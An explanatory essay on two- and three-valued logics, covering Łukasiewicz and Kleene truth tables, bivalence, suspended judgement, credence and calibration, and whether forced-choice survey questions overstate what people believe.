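# Two-Valued and Three-Valued Logic, and Whether Leaving Out "Unknown" Biases Judgement

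## Three places where "unknown" can appear

In a two-valued logic, such as the classical logic that most textbooks teach first, every proposition has exactly one of two values, true or false. A three-valued logic adds another value, which logicians have read in several ways, including "possible", "undefined", "undecided" and, very often, "unknown". Adding "unknown" is appealing because people are ignorant of most things. It also goes together with a psychological claim that people who may answer only "true" or "false" become too confident in whichever answer is likelier. Assessing that claim requires distinguishing three uses of "unknown", which can apply to a proposition, to a person's state of mind or to a box on a form.

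Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a cup before anybody looks. A logician who works with three values could give the sentence "The coin shows heads" the third one, an unknown value, because nothing that anyone in the room knows settles it. An onlooker who considers the question may neither believe nor disbelieve that the coin shows heads, which is suspended judgement. If the onlooker then receives a form with the sentence and boxes marked "true", "false" and "don't know", the last box is an unknown option.

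Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Without a "don't know" box, the onlooker is just as undecided but has to tick "true" or "false", a format called a forced choice. An onlooker who peeked may still tick "don't know" to hide the peeking. Lifting the cup ends the onlooker's indecision but doesn't move the coin. One side of the coin faces up the whole time, so a third truth value for the sentence doesn't describe the coin, and a logician who assigns one has to explain what it does describe.

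### Propositions and their values

A proposition is what a declarative sentence means and what a person believes when they believe something. "It is raining" and its French translation express the same proposition. According to Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, philosophers largely agree on this but agree less about what sort of object a proposition is. A proposition's truth value is its standing with respect to truth, which in classical logic is either true or false.

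Bivalence is the principle that every proposition, including one nobody has checked, is either true or false, and not both. The law of excluded middle is the principle that every sentence of the form "p or not p" is true. An example is "Either the hidden coin shows heads or it does not."

Bivalence and excluded middle are easy to confuse because both hold in classical logic, where the first implies the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives the derivation. An "or" sentence is true when at least one of its parts is true, and "not p" is true exactly when p is false. So if p is either true or false, then either p or "not p" is true, which makes "p or not p" true.

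The step back from excluded middle to bivalence is less secure, because a logic can keep excluded middle without being bivalent. Aristotle, on the reading the encyclopedia considers most plausible, held that "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is today neither true nor false, while "Either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there will not" is true. Supervaluationism, a modern theory, makes this combination precise by considering every course history could still take. A sentence is true if it is true in all of these histories, false if it is false in all of them, and otherwise neither. The battle happens in some histories but not in others, so the sentence about the battle is neither true nor false. The "either/or" sentence is true because every history either contains a battle tomorrow or lacks one.

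This has two drawbacks. First, the "or" sentence is now true although neither of its halves is, so the logic is no longer truth-functional, meaning that the value of a compound sentence does not depend only on the values of its parts. Second, the supervaluationist has to reject the seemingly harmless principle that if p, then "p" is true, and if not p, then "p" is false. Together with "p or not p", these two conditionals imply that "p" is either true or false, which is bivalence again. The three-valued logic of the Polish philosopher Jan Łukasiewicz uses truth tables, so it remains truth-functional, but excluded middle does not hold in it.

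### No truth value, or none that anyone knows

Aristotle argued that if "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" were true today, the battle would be bound to happen, and if it were false today, the battle would be impossible. He thought the battle was neither inevitable nor impossible, so he concluded that the sentence is neither true nor false. His argument does not depend on anyone's ignorance. By contrast, "There was a sea battle yesterday" is true or false because of what happened, even if the news never arrives.

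Łukasiewicz reached his third value in the same way. The Open Logic Project's *Lukasiewicz logic* reproduces the passage, in which he considers whether he will be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of the following year. He supposes that the visit is possible but not necessary. If the sentence predicting it were true now, the visit would be necessary; if it were false now, the visit would be impossible. Both contradict the supposition, so the sentence must have a value other than 0 (falsity) and 1 (truth). Łukasiewicz wrote this value as ½ and called it "the possible". His German text says that the visit is not yet *entschieden*, "decided". *Are Some Propositions Neither True Nor False?* (1936) interprets this to mean that nothing today determines the matter either way, which fits his remark that the opponents of bivalence lean towards indeterminism. His third value therefore describes the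 world, whereas "unknown" would describe somebody's information about it.

Sentences about the open future may not lack a truth value. Aristotle's argument depends on the premise that a prediction's being true today makes the event necessary, and a defender of bivalence can deny that premise. Ordinary speech gives the defender some support. "The sun will rise tomorrow" seems true, and people assert it without hesitation. If no sentence about a future event that might not happen is true, it is hard to see why that assertion is appropriate.

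In *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, published in Scientific American, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes asking people for the probability of heads before a coin toss, then tossing the coin, peeking at it, covering it and asking again. Most hesitate and then repeat "50–50", although he writes that by then there is "no randomness left—just your ignorance". Before the toss, someone who believes in an open future could say that "The coin will show heads" has no truth value yet. After the toss, "The coin shows heads" is either true or false, but the audience does not know which.

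Dubois (2011) gives this sort of ignorance an exact form, starting from the set B of statements that an agent accepts. A proposition gets a T if B implies it, an F if B implies its negation, and a U if B implies neither. The onlooker accepts that a coin lies under the cup and that it shows either heads or tails. Neither "heads" nor "not heads" follows, so "The coin shows heads" gets a U. When the cup comes off and the onlooker adds what is now visible to B, the U changes to a T or an F, although the coin has not changed. The marks describe what follows from B, so every proposition can have one of them and still be either true or false. *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* finds the same confusion between truth values and states of information behind the use of a well-known four-valued logic to reason from incomplete and conflicting reports.

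### Suspended judgement and credence

In the simplest picture, a person's attitude to a proposition is belief, disbelief (belief in its negation) or suspended judgement. Someone suspends judgement when they have considered the proposition and neither believe nor disbelieve it.

The word "attitude" matters in that definition, as Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues. Merely having no belief is too little: cave dwellers had no belief about whether a particle collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgement about it. Adding that the person has considered the question is still not enough. Friedman imagines a reader who starts to wonder whether her mother once sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial. The plumber calls, and the reader drops the question. This reader has considered the proposition and has no belief about it, yet has not taken up any position.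 Someone who thinks it over, finds no evidence and settles on being undecided has taken one up. (Friedman also doubts that prior consideration is strictly necessary, since a blow to the head might in principle leave a person agnostic about something new. Cases of that kind will not matter for questionnaires.)

Friedman remarks that a person who suspends judgement may still favour one answer, as long as they have not decided that it is true. Friedman adds that calling such a person neutral does not mean that they think the proposition has a third truth value. The onlooker can be wholly undecided about the coin and still be quite sure that it shows one side or the other.

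People can lean towards an answer to different degrees, which the three-way picture does not represent. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, the philosopher Elizabeth Jackson believes both that the sun will rise tomorrow and that she will go to the gym later in the day, but her credence is about 0.9999 in the sunrise and about 0.8 in the gym. An older tradition measured credences by bets, so that a person willing to pay $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and nothing otherwise, has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Jackson regards betting as a useful but imperfect guide, partly because we can imagine a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences, and so no interest in any bet.

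Someone with no special information about the hidden coin will have a credence of 0.5 in heads, while someone who has peeked will have a credence of 1 or 0 in the same proposition. Spiegelhalter sometimes performs his demonstration with a two-headed coin, to show the audience that even their first "50–50" depended on trusting him. Whether suspending judgement is more than having a middling credence is a separate question. Jackson (2020) surveys the main views on how belief and credence relate in *The relationship between belief and credence*.

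### Calibration and overconfidence

A single credence of 0.8 is hard to grade because the proposition turns out either true or false, but a long run of them is easier. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated person gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Calibration is different from knowledge. Someone who calls "heads" for a hundred hidden fair coins, with 50% confidence each time, will be right about half the time and so be well calibrated, without knowing how any of the coins landed.

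Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, when the difference is positive. In a ten-question quiz that the behavioural-science organisation BIT gave its readers, the average person was 72% sure of being correct and answered 60% correctly, so overconfidence was 12 percentage points. Other writers use the word differently, and Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, found three distinct definitions in the research literature. One is overestimating one's own performance, as when a student who got three quiz items right believes they got five right.

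An average can also hide bad calibration. Suppose a person claims certainty on half of a set of questions and 50% confidence on the other half, and gets 75% right in each half. Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so overconfidence is zero, even though a quarter of the answers given with certainty are wrong.

### Three claims about true-or-false questions

The idea that true-or-false questions inflate confidence conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the recorded answers overstate what people believe. The second is that having to choose an answer makes people surer of it. The third is that when people reason onward from an uncertain matter, they treat the likelier answer as certain.

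Arithmetic is enough to establish the claim about records. Suppose the coin is bent, and 100 onlookers know it lands heads six times in ten. Each has a credence of 0.6 that the coin under the cup shows heads. Each gets a form with two boxes, "true" and "false", and wants to answer correctly. Ticking "true" gives a 60% chance of being correct and ticking "false" gives 40%, so all 100 tick "true". A researcher who takes each tick as a firm belief will report unanimous conviction, though nobody is more than 60% confident. All 100 would also tick "true" if every credence were 0.51, or 0.99.

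The onlookers are not overconfident. Over many tosses of this coin, about 60% of their ticks would be right, which matches the confidence they would state if asked. If the researcher scored each tick as 100% confidence, the calculation would show 40 points of overconfidence, all of which would come from the scoring. Adding a "don't know" box would not necessarily give a better record of their beliefs. All 100 might tick it, and the form would then omit their shared lean towards heads.

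Real surveys show a similar gap. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French-language work on how people respond to fake news, cites an analysis of the questionnaires behind 180 surveys. More than 90% of the surveys offered no "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" option and used wording that encouraged guessing, such as "would you say that...". Together these features raised the share of incorrect answers from 16% to 25%. Counting only respondents who said they were confident in their answer lowered the share to 5%. Because the wording also encouraged guessing, the nine-point increase cannot be attributed to the missing option alone. The drop to 5% is more informative, because it suggests that most of the recorded errors were not convictions. Even stated confidence may be weak evidence of conviction, because *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham, 2022) finds that surveys generally fail to identify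 firmly held false beliefs.

Unlike any of this, the claim about the people requires their minds to change. Suppose the 100 onlookers tick "true" and then state their confidence, and the average has risen from 60% to 70% although no one has learned anything new about the coin. Over many tosses they would still be right 60% of the time, so they would now be overconfident by 10 percentage points. Evidence of such a change has to come from measuring confidence, ideally by comparing people who had to choose with similar people who did not, because a tally can be lopsided without anyone's confidence changing.

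The claim about inference could hold even if stated confidence never changed. Psychologists call it belief digitization when someone treats a merely likely hypothesis as certain while drawing further conclusions from it. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of showing heads, and an onlooker will draw a ticket from one box if it shows heads and from another if it shows tails. In the heads box 90% of the tickets win a prize, and in the tails box 10% do. The chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, but an onlooker who reasons as if the coin certainly showed heads will put it at 90%. The same onlooker might still answer "60%" when asked directly about the coin, and could make the error without filling in a form.

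## How three-valued logics calculate

If "The coin shows heads" has a third value, we still need a way to determine the value of "The coin shows heads and it is raining". A truth-functional logic determines this value using tables for the connectives, the words "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then" that build longer sentences from shorter ones. The two best-known sets of three-valued tables come from different problems, one about the future and one about computation. The two sets differ in only one entry, but that entry affects which sentences count as logical laws and whether new information can overturn an earlier answer.

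### Unsettled futures and unfinished computations

Łukasiewicz thought two-valued logic threatened free action, because if a prediction is already true today, nobody is free to make it false. In a lecture in Warsaw in March 1918, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jan Łukasiewicz* (2014), he declared "a spiritual war upon all coercion that restricts man's free creative activity", and he counted two-valued logic as part of that coercion.

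Łukasiewicz's first published argument for the third value, based on a talk of June 1920, does not mention his trip to Warsaw. Simons (2014), in *Łukasiewicz and the Several Senses of Possibility*, sets out the steps. Suppose, as Łukasiewicz thought a determinist would, that "p", "necessarily p" and "possibly p" always have the same value. Suppose also that whatever is possible might also not happen, so that "possibly p" and "possibly not p" have the same value. Then "p" and "not p" have the same value. With only two values this is absurd, because negation turns true into false and false into true. Łukasiewicz kept the assumptions and added a third value, halfway between true and false, which negation leaves unchanged, so that "p" and "not p" can both have it.

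The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a determinist can reject the first assumption and hold that some things are true without being necessary. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham also considered a third value and concluded that one can believe in freedom without giving up bivalence.

The American logician Stephen Kleene used a third value to deal with a problem in computation, not to argue against determinism. In 1938 he was studying functions that a step-by-step procedure computes for some inputs but not for others. For example, a program might go through the whole numbers one at a time, looking for one with a certain property, and stop when it finds one. If no such number exists, the program runs for ever without giving an output. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*, Kleene used the third value for such cases, in which the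 output is undefined, and later wrote it as **u**. A prediction can be checked when the day comes, but a computation of this kind may never produce an answer, and somebody watching it may be unable to tell whether it will run for ever or is just slow.

### The strong Kleene tables

We can write 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for the third value. In the strong Kleene tables, "not a" has the value 1 − a, "a and b" has the smaller value, min(a, b), and "a or b" has the larger, max(a, b). These formulas also describe classical logic, where a and b can only be 0 or 1. Order doesn't matter for "and" or "or", so six rows cover every case.

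| a | b | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry depends on whether the missing information could change the result. The negation of an unsettled sentence is unsettled, because it will be false if the sentence turns out true and true if the sentence turns out false. An "and" sentence with one false half is false whatever happens to the other half. If one half is true and the other is unsettled, the result depends on the unsettled half, so the whole gets ½. An "or" sentence is true if either half is true, and gets ½ if one half is false and the other is unsettled. When both halves are unsettled, "and" and "or" both give ½, because two unrelated sentences might both turn out true or both turn out false. The three rows without a ½ match classical logic.

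Łukasiewicz's tables for these three connectives are the same, and the Open Logic Project explains them in the same way, by how the part about the future might turn out. The tables also suit Kleene's computations. Panti, in *Multi-valued Logics*, describes the strong connectives as letting a computation reach an answer even if some of the computations inside it never do. For example, a program evaluating "A and B" could check both parts at once and return "false" as soon as either check did.

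The strong tables are also the natural ones for "unknown". Ciucci's lecture slides, *Three-values*, quote a description of the third value as a category for propositions whose value "we either do not know or choose for the moment to disregard". According to that description, such propositions can still be true or false, so this reading of ½ is compatible with bivalence. Hazen and Pelletier (2017) offer a similar reading in *K3, Ł3, LP, RM3, A3, FDE, M*, but warn that it considers one connective at a time. When nobody knows whether p is true, the tables give "p and not p" the value ½, even though it seems plainly false. This is the root of the objection that knowledge is not truth-functional.

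### Two versions of "if"

Kleene treated "if a then b" as short for "not a, or b", which gives it the value max(1 − a, b). Łukasiewicz's conditional has the value min(1, 1 − a + b). *Many-Valued Logics*, an encyclopedia article, describes this second value as 1 minus however far the value drops from a to b. If b is at least as high as a, there is no drop and the conditional is true.

| | b = 1 | b = ½ | b = 0 |
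|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 1** | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| **a = ½** | 1 | Kleene ½, Łukasiewicz 1 | ½ |
| **a = 0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two formulas differ only in the middle cell, where Kleene's gives max(½, ½) = ½ and Łukasiewicz's gives min(1, 1 − ½ + ½) = 1.

Łukasiewicz's own view of the future favours Kleene's entry. If neither a nor b is settled, a might turn out true and b false, so the conditional should be unsettled too. The Open Logic Project explains that he departed from this entry because he was willing to lose "p or not p" and "not both p and not p" as laws, but not "if p then p". Both parts of "if p then p" have the same value, so keeping it true required a 1 in the middle cell.

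With Łukasiewicz's table, every other conditional with two unsettled parts is also true. Panti gives the example of tomorrow's rain and the proof, within ten years, of a famous conjecture that was open when he wrote. Most people would accept "If it rains tomorrow, it rains tomorrow", but they would be uneasy about calling "If it rains tomorrow, the conjecture will be proved" true. A truth-functional conditional has to give both sentences the same value, because that value depends only on the values of their parts, which are all ½. Łukasiewicz's conditional makes both true, while Kleene's leaves both unsettled, even the trivial one.

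Philosophers still argue about whether Łukasiewicz's system suits the open future. Kachi (2009), in *Bourne on Future Contingents and Three-Valued Logic*, argues that Bourne's rival system is no improvement and that it is better to rethink what the middle value means. There are also other conditionals, including one by Bruno de Finetti that takes the third value whenever its "if" part is false.

Łukasiewicz's formulas work for all the numbers between 0 and 1, not just for three values. Simons quotes him as preferring, in 1930, infinitely many values because possibility may come in degrees. This makes him the inventor of what others called fuzzy logic some four decades later.

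### What follows from what

Truth tables give values to sentences, but a logic also needs a rule for which arguments are valid. Logicians provide one by choosing designated values, the values that make a sentence good enough to assert. An argument is valid if its conclusion has a designated value whenever all its premises do. A tautology, or logical law, is a sentence that has a designated value in every case. In strong Kleene logic, known as K3, and in Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic, Ł3, the only designated value is 1.

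K3 has no tautologies, not even "if p then p". If every basic sentence (one with no connectives) has the value ½, then so does every sentence built from them. Negation gives 1 − ½ = ½. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger, so both give ½ when the two values are ½. Kleene's conditional is made from "not" and "or", so it also gives ½. No sentence, however long, can therefore reach 1 under this assignment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an exception for languages with a special symbol that is true by stipulation.

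In Ł3 the same sentence has the value min(1, 1 − a + a), which is 1 for any a, so it is a tautology. Many other classical laws survive too, such as "if not p, then if p then q". "p or not p" does not, since its value is ½ when p has the value ½. One might expect a lost classical law at least never to come out false, but the Open Logic Project has a counterexample:

not (if p then not p), or not (if not p then p).

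This sentence is always true in classical logic, but in Łukasiewicz's logic it is false when p has the value ½. "Not p" then also has the value ½, so both conditionals inside the brackets have the value ½ on both sides, and Łukasiewicz's table makes them true. Their negations are therefore false, so the whole "or" sentence is false.

K3 has no laws, but it still has valid arguments. One is modus ponens, the step from a conditional and its "if" part to its "then" part. If "p" and "if p then q" both have the value 1 in K3, then max(1 − 1, q) is 1, so q is 1. The corresponding sentence, "if p, and if p then q, then q", is not a law of K3, because it has the value ½ when p and q do. Modus ponens is also valid in Ł3, and the sentence is not a law there either, though a different case is needed to show it. When p is ½ and q is 0, "if p then q" is ½, so the sentence's combined "if" part is ½. Its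 "then" part is 0, and in Ł3 a conditional with those values is ½.

In classical logic, an argument from A to B is valid exactly when the sentence "if A, then B" is logically true. People rely on this whenever they assume A, derive B and conclude "if A, then B". Hazen and Pelletier quote the logician Solomon Feferman's judgement that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning" is possible in K3. They are more hopeful, and look for better conditionals to add to such logics.

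Changing which values are designated changes the logic, even if the truth tables stay the same. If both 1 and ½ are designated, the result is the Logic of Paradox, in which ½ usually means "both true and false". Every classical tautology is valid again, because none can take the value 0 in the strong tables, but modus ponens fails. Let p be ½ and q be 0. Then "if p then q" is max(½, 0), or ½, so both premises are designated but the conclusion is false. Someone who reads ½ as "unknown" and designates it would accept whatever they do not know to be false, and could then infer something they do know to be false. That is a good reason to designate only 1 when the third value represents ignorance.

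The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the choice to three descriptions of a valid argument that are equivalent in classical logic but differ when the strong tables are used with three values. If an argument is valid when true premises guarantee a true conclusion, the result is K3. If it is valid when a false conclusion guarantees a false premise, the result is the Logic of Paradox. If it is valid when the conclusion's value is never lower than the lowest value among the premises, the valid arguments are those that are valid in both K3 and the Logic of Paradox.

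### When one bad part spoils the whole

The Russian logician Dmitri Bochvar, also in 1938, wanted to block paradoxes such as Russell's, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. He read the third value as "meaningless" or "paradoxical", and held that a sentence with a meaningless part is itself meaningless. In his tables, a compound therefore has the third value if any of its parts does, and its classical value otherwise. Kleene arrived at the same tables, which he called weak, by supposing that an unfinished computation delays every computation that needs its result. Similarly, an error in a spreadsheet cell spreads to the formulas that use that cell.

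The strong and weak tables for "and", "or" and Kleene's "if" part company where one component would be enough to decide the matter.

| Compound | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| false and third value | false | third value |
| true or third value | true | third value |
| if false, then third value | true | third value |
| if third value, then true | true | third value |

In the weak tables, the third value is no longer halfway between false and true, so min and max do not describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes this value as an asterisk instead of ½. Some very simple arguments also fail. If 1 is the only designated value, "It is raining" does not imply "It is raining or p", because p might be nonsense.

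This is reasonable when a sentence is nonsense, but it discards information when the sentence's truth is merely unknown. Someone who doesn't know how the hidden coin landed still knows that "The coin shows heads and Paris is in Spain" is false. The Open Logic Project therefore uses the weak tables when the third value means "undefined" and the strong tables when it means "unknown". Database query languages that handle missing entries also use the strong tables for "not", "and" and "or".

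### One sentence as the news comes in

In the sentence "If it snows or the bus drivers strike tomorrow, the school will close," each of the three parts is both unsettled and unknown the evening before. Each part therefore has the value ½, whether the third value means "unsettled" or "unknown." The strong table gives "it snows or the drivers strike" the value max(½, ½), which is ½. Kleene's conditional then gives the whole sentence max(1 − ½, ½), which is ½, while Łukasiewicz's gives it min(1, 1 − ½ + ½), which is 1. The weak tables give the whole sentence the third value because at least one of its parts has it.

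The next morning the drivers strike. The "or" part becomes max(½, 1), which is 1, even though nobody yet knows whether it will snow. Later the school opens as usual, and by midnight no snow has fallen. The table shows the value of the whole sentence at each stage of the day. The weak column also uses ½ for the third value.

| News so far | Snow | Strike | School closes | Kleene (strong) | Łukasiewicz | Weak |
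|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| The drivers strike | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| The school opens | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| No snow falls | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In strong Kleene logic the sentence stays at ½ until the school opens, and is false from then on, whatever the weather. In the weak tables it stays at ½ until midnight, although it is clearly false by breakfast. In Łukasiewicz's logic it starts out true, changes to ½ and ends up false.

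A defender of Łukasiewicz could reply that his conditional compares the values two sentences have now, so its own value can properly change when theirs do. But then a conditional's having the value 1 does not mean that the matter is settled. Someone who took it as settled the evening before would have told the parents something that turned out to be wrong.

### Why strong Kleene answers last

The behaviour of the Kleene column is general. If a compound sentence has the value 1 or 0 in strong Kleene logic while some of its parts are still at ½, then changing any of those parts to 1 or 0 leaves the value of the compound as it was. It is enough to check one connective at a time:

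- "Not a" is settled only if a is, and a settled a does not change.
- "a and b" is 0 only if at least one part is already 0. That part stays 0 and keeps the whole at 0. The whole is 1 only if both parts are already 1, and both stay that way.
- "a or b" is the mirror image. One part already at 1 keeps the whole at 1, and the whole is 0 only if both parts are already 0.

Kleene's "if" is defined using "not" and "or", so it needs no separate check. Longer sentences are built from basic ones using these connectives. If a connective gives true or false while some of its parts are unknown, finding out the values of those parts cannot change the result. The same is therefore true of any sentence built this way.

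Kleene built this into his tables through a condition he called regularity. *An Introduction to Kleene Logics, Class One* (Paoli, 2026) states it in terms of rows and columns. If a table gives a definite answer when one part has the third value, it must give the same answer for every value of that part, as long as the other part stays the same. The entry 0 for "½ and 0" passes, because "1 and 0" and "0 and 0" are also 0. The weak tables pass because they never give a definite answer when a part has the third value. Łukasiewicz's conditional fails in the one cell where it differs from Kleene's. It gives 1 for "if ½ then ½" but ½ for "if 1 then ½", as in the bus strike example.

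Regularity also explains why the strong tables have no more definite entries than they do. For example, "½ and 1" cannot be 0 or 1, because a definite entry would have to match both "0 and 1", which is 0, and "1 and 1", which is 1.

The guarantee covers new information but not corrections. If the report of the strike was a mistake, a part of the sentence changes from 1 to 0, and the value of the whole sentence may change too. The tables also don't always give an answer as soon as one is available. "Either it will snow tomorrow or it will not" has the value ½ the evening before, although it will turn out true whatever the weather.

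## Why truth tables cannot track what is known

Kleene's table for "or" leaves "Either it will snow tomorrow or it will not" at ½. No table can do better if its third value means "unknown", and the proof takes only a few lines.

### One entry, two answers

Suppose p is either true or false, nobody knows which, and a truth table gives such sentences the value U.

1. "Not p" also has the value U, because anyone who knew whether "not p" was true would know whether p was.
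2. "p or p" should have the value U, because it amounts to p.
3. "p or not p" should have the value "true", because it is true whichever way p turns out.
4. Both "or" sentences join a part with the value U to another part with the value U, so the table gives them the same value.

When p is unknown (U), so is "not p". The entry for "U or U" would then have to be U for "p or p" but true for "p or not p". The table for "and" has the same problem, since "p and p" is unknown while "p and not p" is false.

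Kleene's choice of U is the cautious one, and it is right for two unrelated sentences. Adding more middle values wouldn't help either, as long as p and "not p" can share one. Any reason for giving "heads" a particular middle value is usually just as good a reason for giving it to "tails".

The proof assumes that p is either true or false. Łukasiewicz thought that a sentence about next year's trip to Warsaw was neither, so he could reject the third step. The argument therefore counts against "unknown" as a value in a truth table, but not against "indeterminate". It also assumes that a sentence is known whenever it follows from the available information, even if nobody has noticed. People miss many such consequences, including some that need only a short argument by cases.

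The tables can give different values to two statements that are equivalent in classical logic. Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry, in *Borderline vs. Unknown*, compare "a or b" with "a, or else not a and b". If b is true and a is unknown, the strong Kleene tables give "a or b" the value max(½, 1), which is 1, but give the longer version max(½, min(½, 1)), which is ½. If the tables tracked knowledge, someone who can see the rain but not the coin would know that "the coin shows heads or it is raining", but not that "the coin shows heads, or else it doesn't and it is raining".

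### Truth and information about truth

Dubois, a computer scientist, has long argued that the trouble starts when people confuse a sentence's truth value with the information someone has about it. Ciucci and Dubois (2012), in *Three-valued logics for incomplete information and epistemic logic*, trace the confusion to ordinary speech, in which "it is true" is often short for "I know that it is true". "Unknown" is an alternative to "certainly true" and "certainly false", not to "true".

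Sets of truth values distinguish what is known about a sentence p from whether p is true. If p could only be 1, its status is {1}, or "certainly true". If it could only be 0, its status is {0}. If it could be either, its status is {0, 1}, or "unknown", but p itself still has just one value, 1 or 0.

This notation also explains where the strong Kleene tables come from. When p and q are both unknown, the status of "p or q" is the set of results from combining each value p could have with each value q could have. "0 or 0" is 0 and the other three combinations are 1, so the status is {0, 1}. Repeating this for every entry produces Kleene's tables. For "p or not p", however, two of the four combinations are impossible, because p and "not p" never have the same value. The remaining two, "0 or 1" and "1 or 0", both give 1. The tables wrongly give {0, 1} because they combine the parts as if each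 could vary independently.

A third value that means "borderline" differs from one that means "unknown". In an example from Ciucci and colleagues, Paul is a borderline case of "tall", and we can know this while knowing his exact height. Nobody knows whether George is single, but he either is or isn't, so "George is single or not single" is certain. Some philosophers also reject truth tables for borderline cases, but they need a separate argument, since Paul's case involves no missing information. *Degrees of truth, Ill-Known sets and contradiction* also finds this confusion between knowledge and truth in versions of fuzzy logic that treat a range of possible degrees of truth as if it were itself a degree of truth.

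### Keeping a list of possibilities

The remedy is to list the ways things could be, given everything the person knows, and check each sentence against the whole list instead of assigning "unknown" to sentences one at a time. A sentence is known to be true if it holds in every possibility on the list, known to be false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in some but not others.

Suppose a penny and a dime lie under two cups, so four outcomes are possible. A trustworthy onlooker then peeks and announces only that the coins match. This leaves two possibilities, both heads or both tails.

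| Sentence | If both are heads | If both are tails | Status | Strong Kleene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The penny shows heads | true | false | unknown | ½ |
| The dime shows heads | true | false | unknown | ½ |
| Both coins show heads | true | false | unknown | ½ |
| The penny shows heads or it does not | true | true | known true | ½ |
| The penny shows heads and the dime does not | false | false | known false | ½ |

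Within each possibility, every sentence is either true or false, and the classical truth tables apply. Ignorance arises only because there is more than one possibility. All classical laws still hold, because each is true in every possibility.

An "and" sentence is known exactly when both its parts are known. But we can know an "or" sentence without knowing either part, as in the fourth row. If knowing an "or" sentence always required knowing one of its parts, we would know either p or "not p" for every sentence p, because "p or not p" is always known. So a truth table for "or" can track what someone knows only if that person knows the answer to every question.

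The list can also record information that three values can't. With two coins, there are 3 × 3 = 9 ways of giving each coin's sentence the value 1, ½ or 0. But the four outcomes have 15 non-empty selections, each of which is a possible state of information. Three values can't represent the six in which information about one coin bears on the other, such as "the coins match" or "at least one shows heads". With three coins, the numbers are 27 and 255. After the onlooker's announcement, each coin's sentence still has the value ½, so the values don't record what was announced.

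### A logic with a word for "certain"

Ordinary propositional logic has no way to express that p is unknown. Adding "not p" to a list of accepted sentences records that p is false, and leaving p out records nothing. Dubois (2026), in *Incomplete information, three-valued logics and formal concept analysis*, recommends minimal epistemic logic (MEL), a small logic for reasoning about knowledge or belief. It adds the symbol □, read as "it is certain that". "□p" is true when p holds in every possibility on the person's list. We can then write "p is unknown" as "not □p, and not □(not p)".

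MEL is two-valued throughout. Each possibility makes p true or false, and each list of possibilities makes □p true or false. □ can't appear inside another □, so the logic has no sentences about being certain that one is certain. It also can't express that whatever is certain is true, so "certain" is a safer reading of □ than "known". A person whose list leaves out the actual state of affairs is certain of something false.

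MEL separates two sentences that a three-valued logic has to write in the same way:

- □(p or not p): it is certain that p is either true or false.
- □p or □(not p): it is certain that p is true, or it is certain that p is false.

The first sentence is a law. The second is true only when the person has settled the matter.

Ciucci and Dubois use this language to express what strong Kleene sentences mean when ½ means "unknown". They first move every "not" inwards until it stands directly in front of a basic sentence, so that "not (p or q)" becomes "not p and not q". They then put a □ in front of each basic sentence or negated basic sentence, and leave every "and" and "or" unchanged. The translated sentence is true exactly when the original has the value 1.

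Under this translation, Kleene's "p or not p" becomes "□p or □(not p)", which means that somebody knows whether p is true. This is not a law, because people are often undecided. Its failure is not a counterexample to excluded middle, because the same symbols express a different claim in Kleene's logic.

The translation also shows what Kleene's logic cannot express. Suppose the head teacher announces in the evening that the school will close if it snows or the bus drivers strike. Parents now know the rule, but not whether it will snow, whether the drivers will strike or whether the school will close. In MEL this rule is "□(if it snows or the drivers strike, the school will close)". Kleene's version translates as "It is certain that there will be neither snow nor a strike, or it is certain that the school will close", which is false that evening. A parent using Kleene's logic can't accept the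 rule while its parts remain unknown, because in the translation □ never applies to more than one basic sentence at a time. *Reasoning about ignorance and contradiction* concludes that Kleene logic is less powerful than MEL, both for expressing information and for drawing inferences from it.

Dubois's translation also clarifies Łukasiewicz's conditional. It takes "if p then q" to mean both that if p is certain then q is certain, and that if q is certainly false then p is certainly false. When p and q are both unknown, neither condition is met, so both claims hold trivially. The conditional linking tomorrow's rain to the proof of an unrelated conjecture is therefore true, because it depends only on what people are certain of and requires no connection between rain and mathematics.

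The Logic of Paradox allows a statement to be asserted when its value is either 1 or ½. In *A modal theorem-preserving translation of a class of three-valued logics*, Ciucci and Dubois translate even this logic by replacing "certain" with "possible". "p or not p" then becomes "p is possible or not p is possible", which always holds because the list of possibilities is never empty.

### The same mathematics without ignorance

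Ciucci and colleagues show that a list of possibilities is mathematically identical to supervaluationism, which calls a sentence about the future true if it is true in every course history could still take. Supervaluationists consider a set of admissible assignments of true or false to every sentence. If a person's possibilities are those same assignments, a sentence is certain for that person exactly when it is true on all of them.

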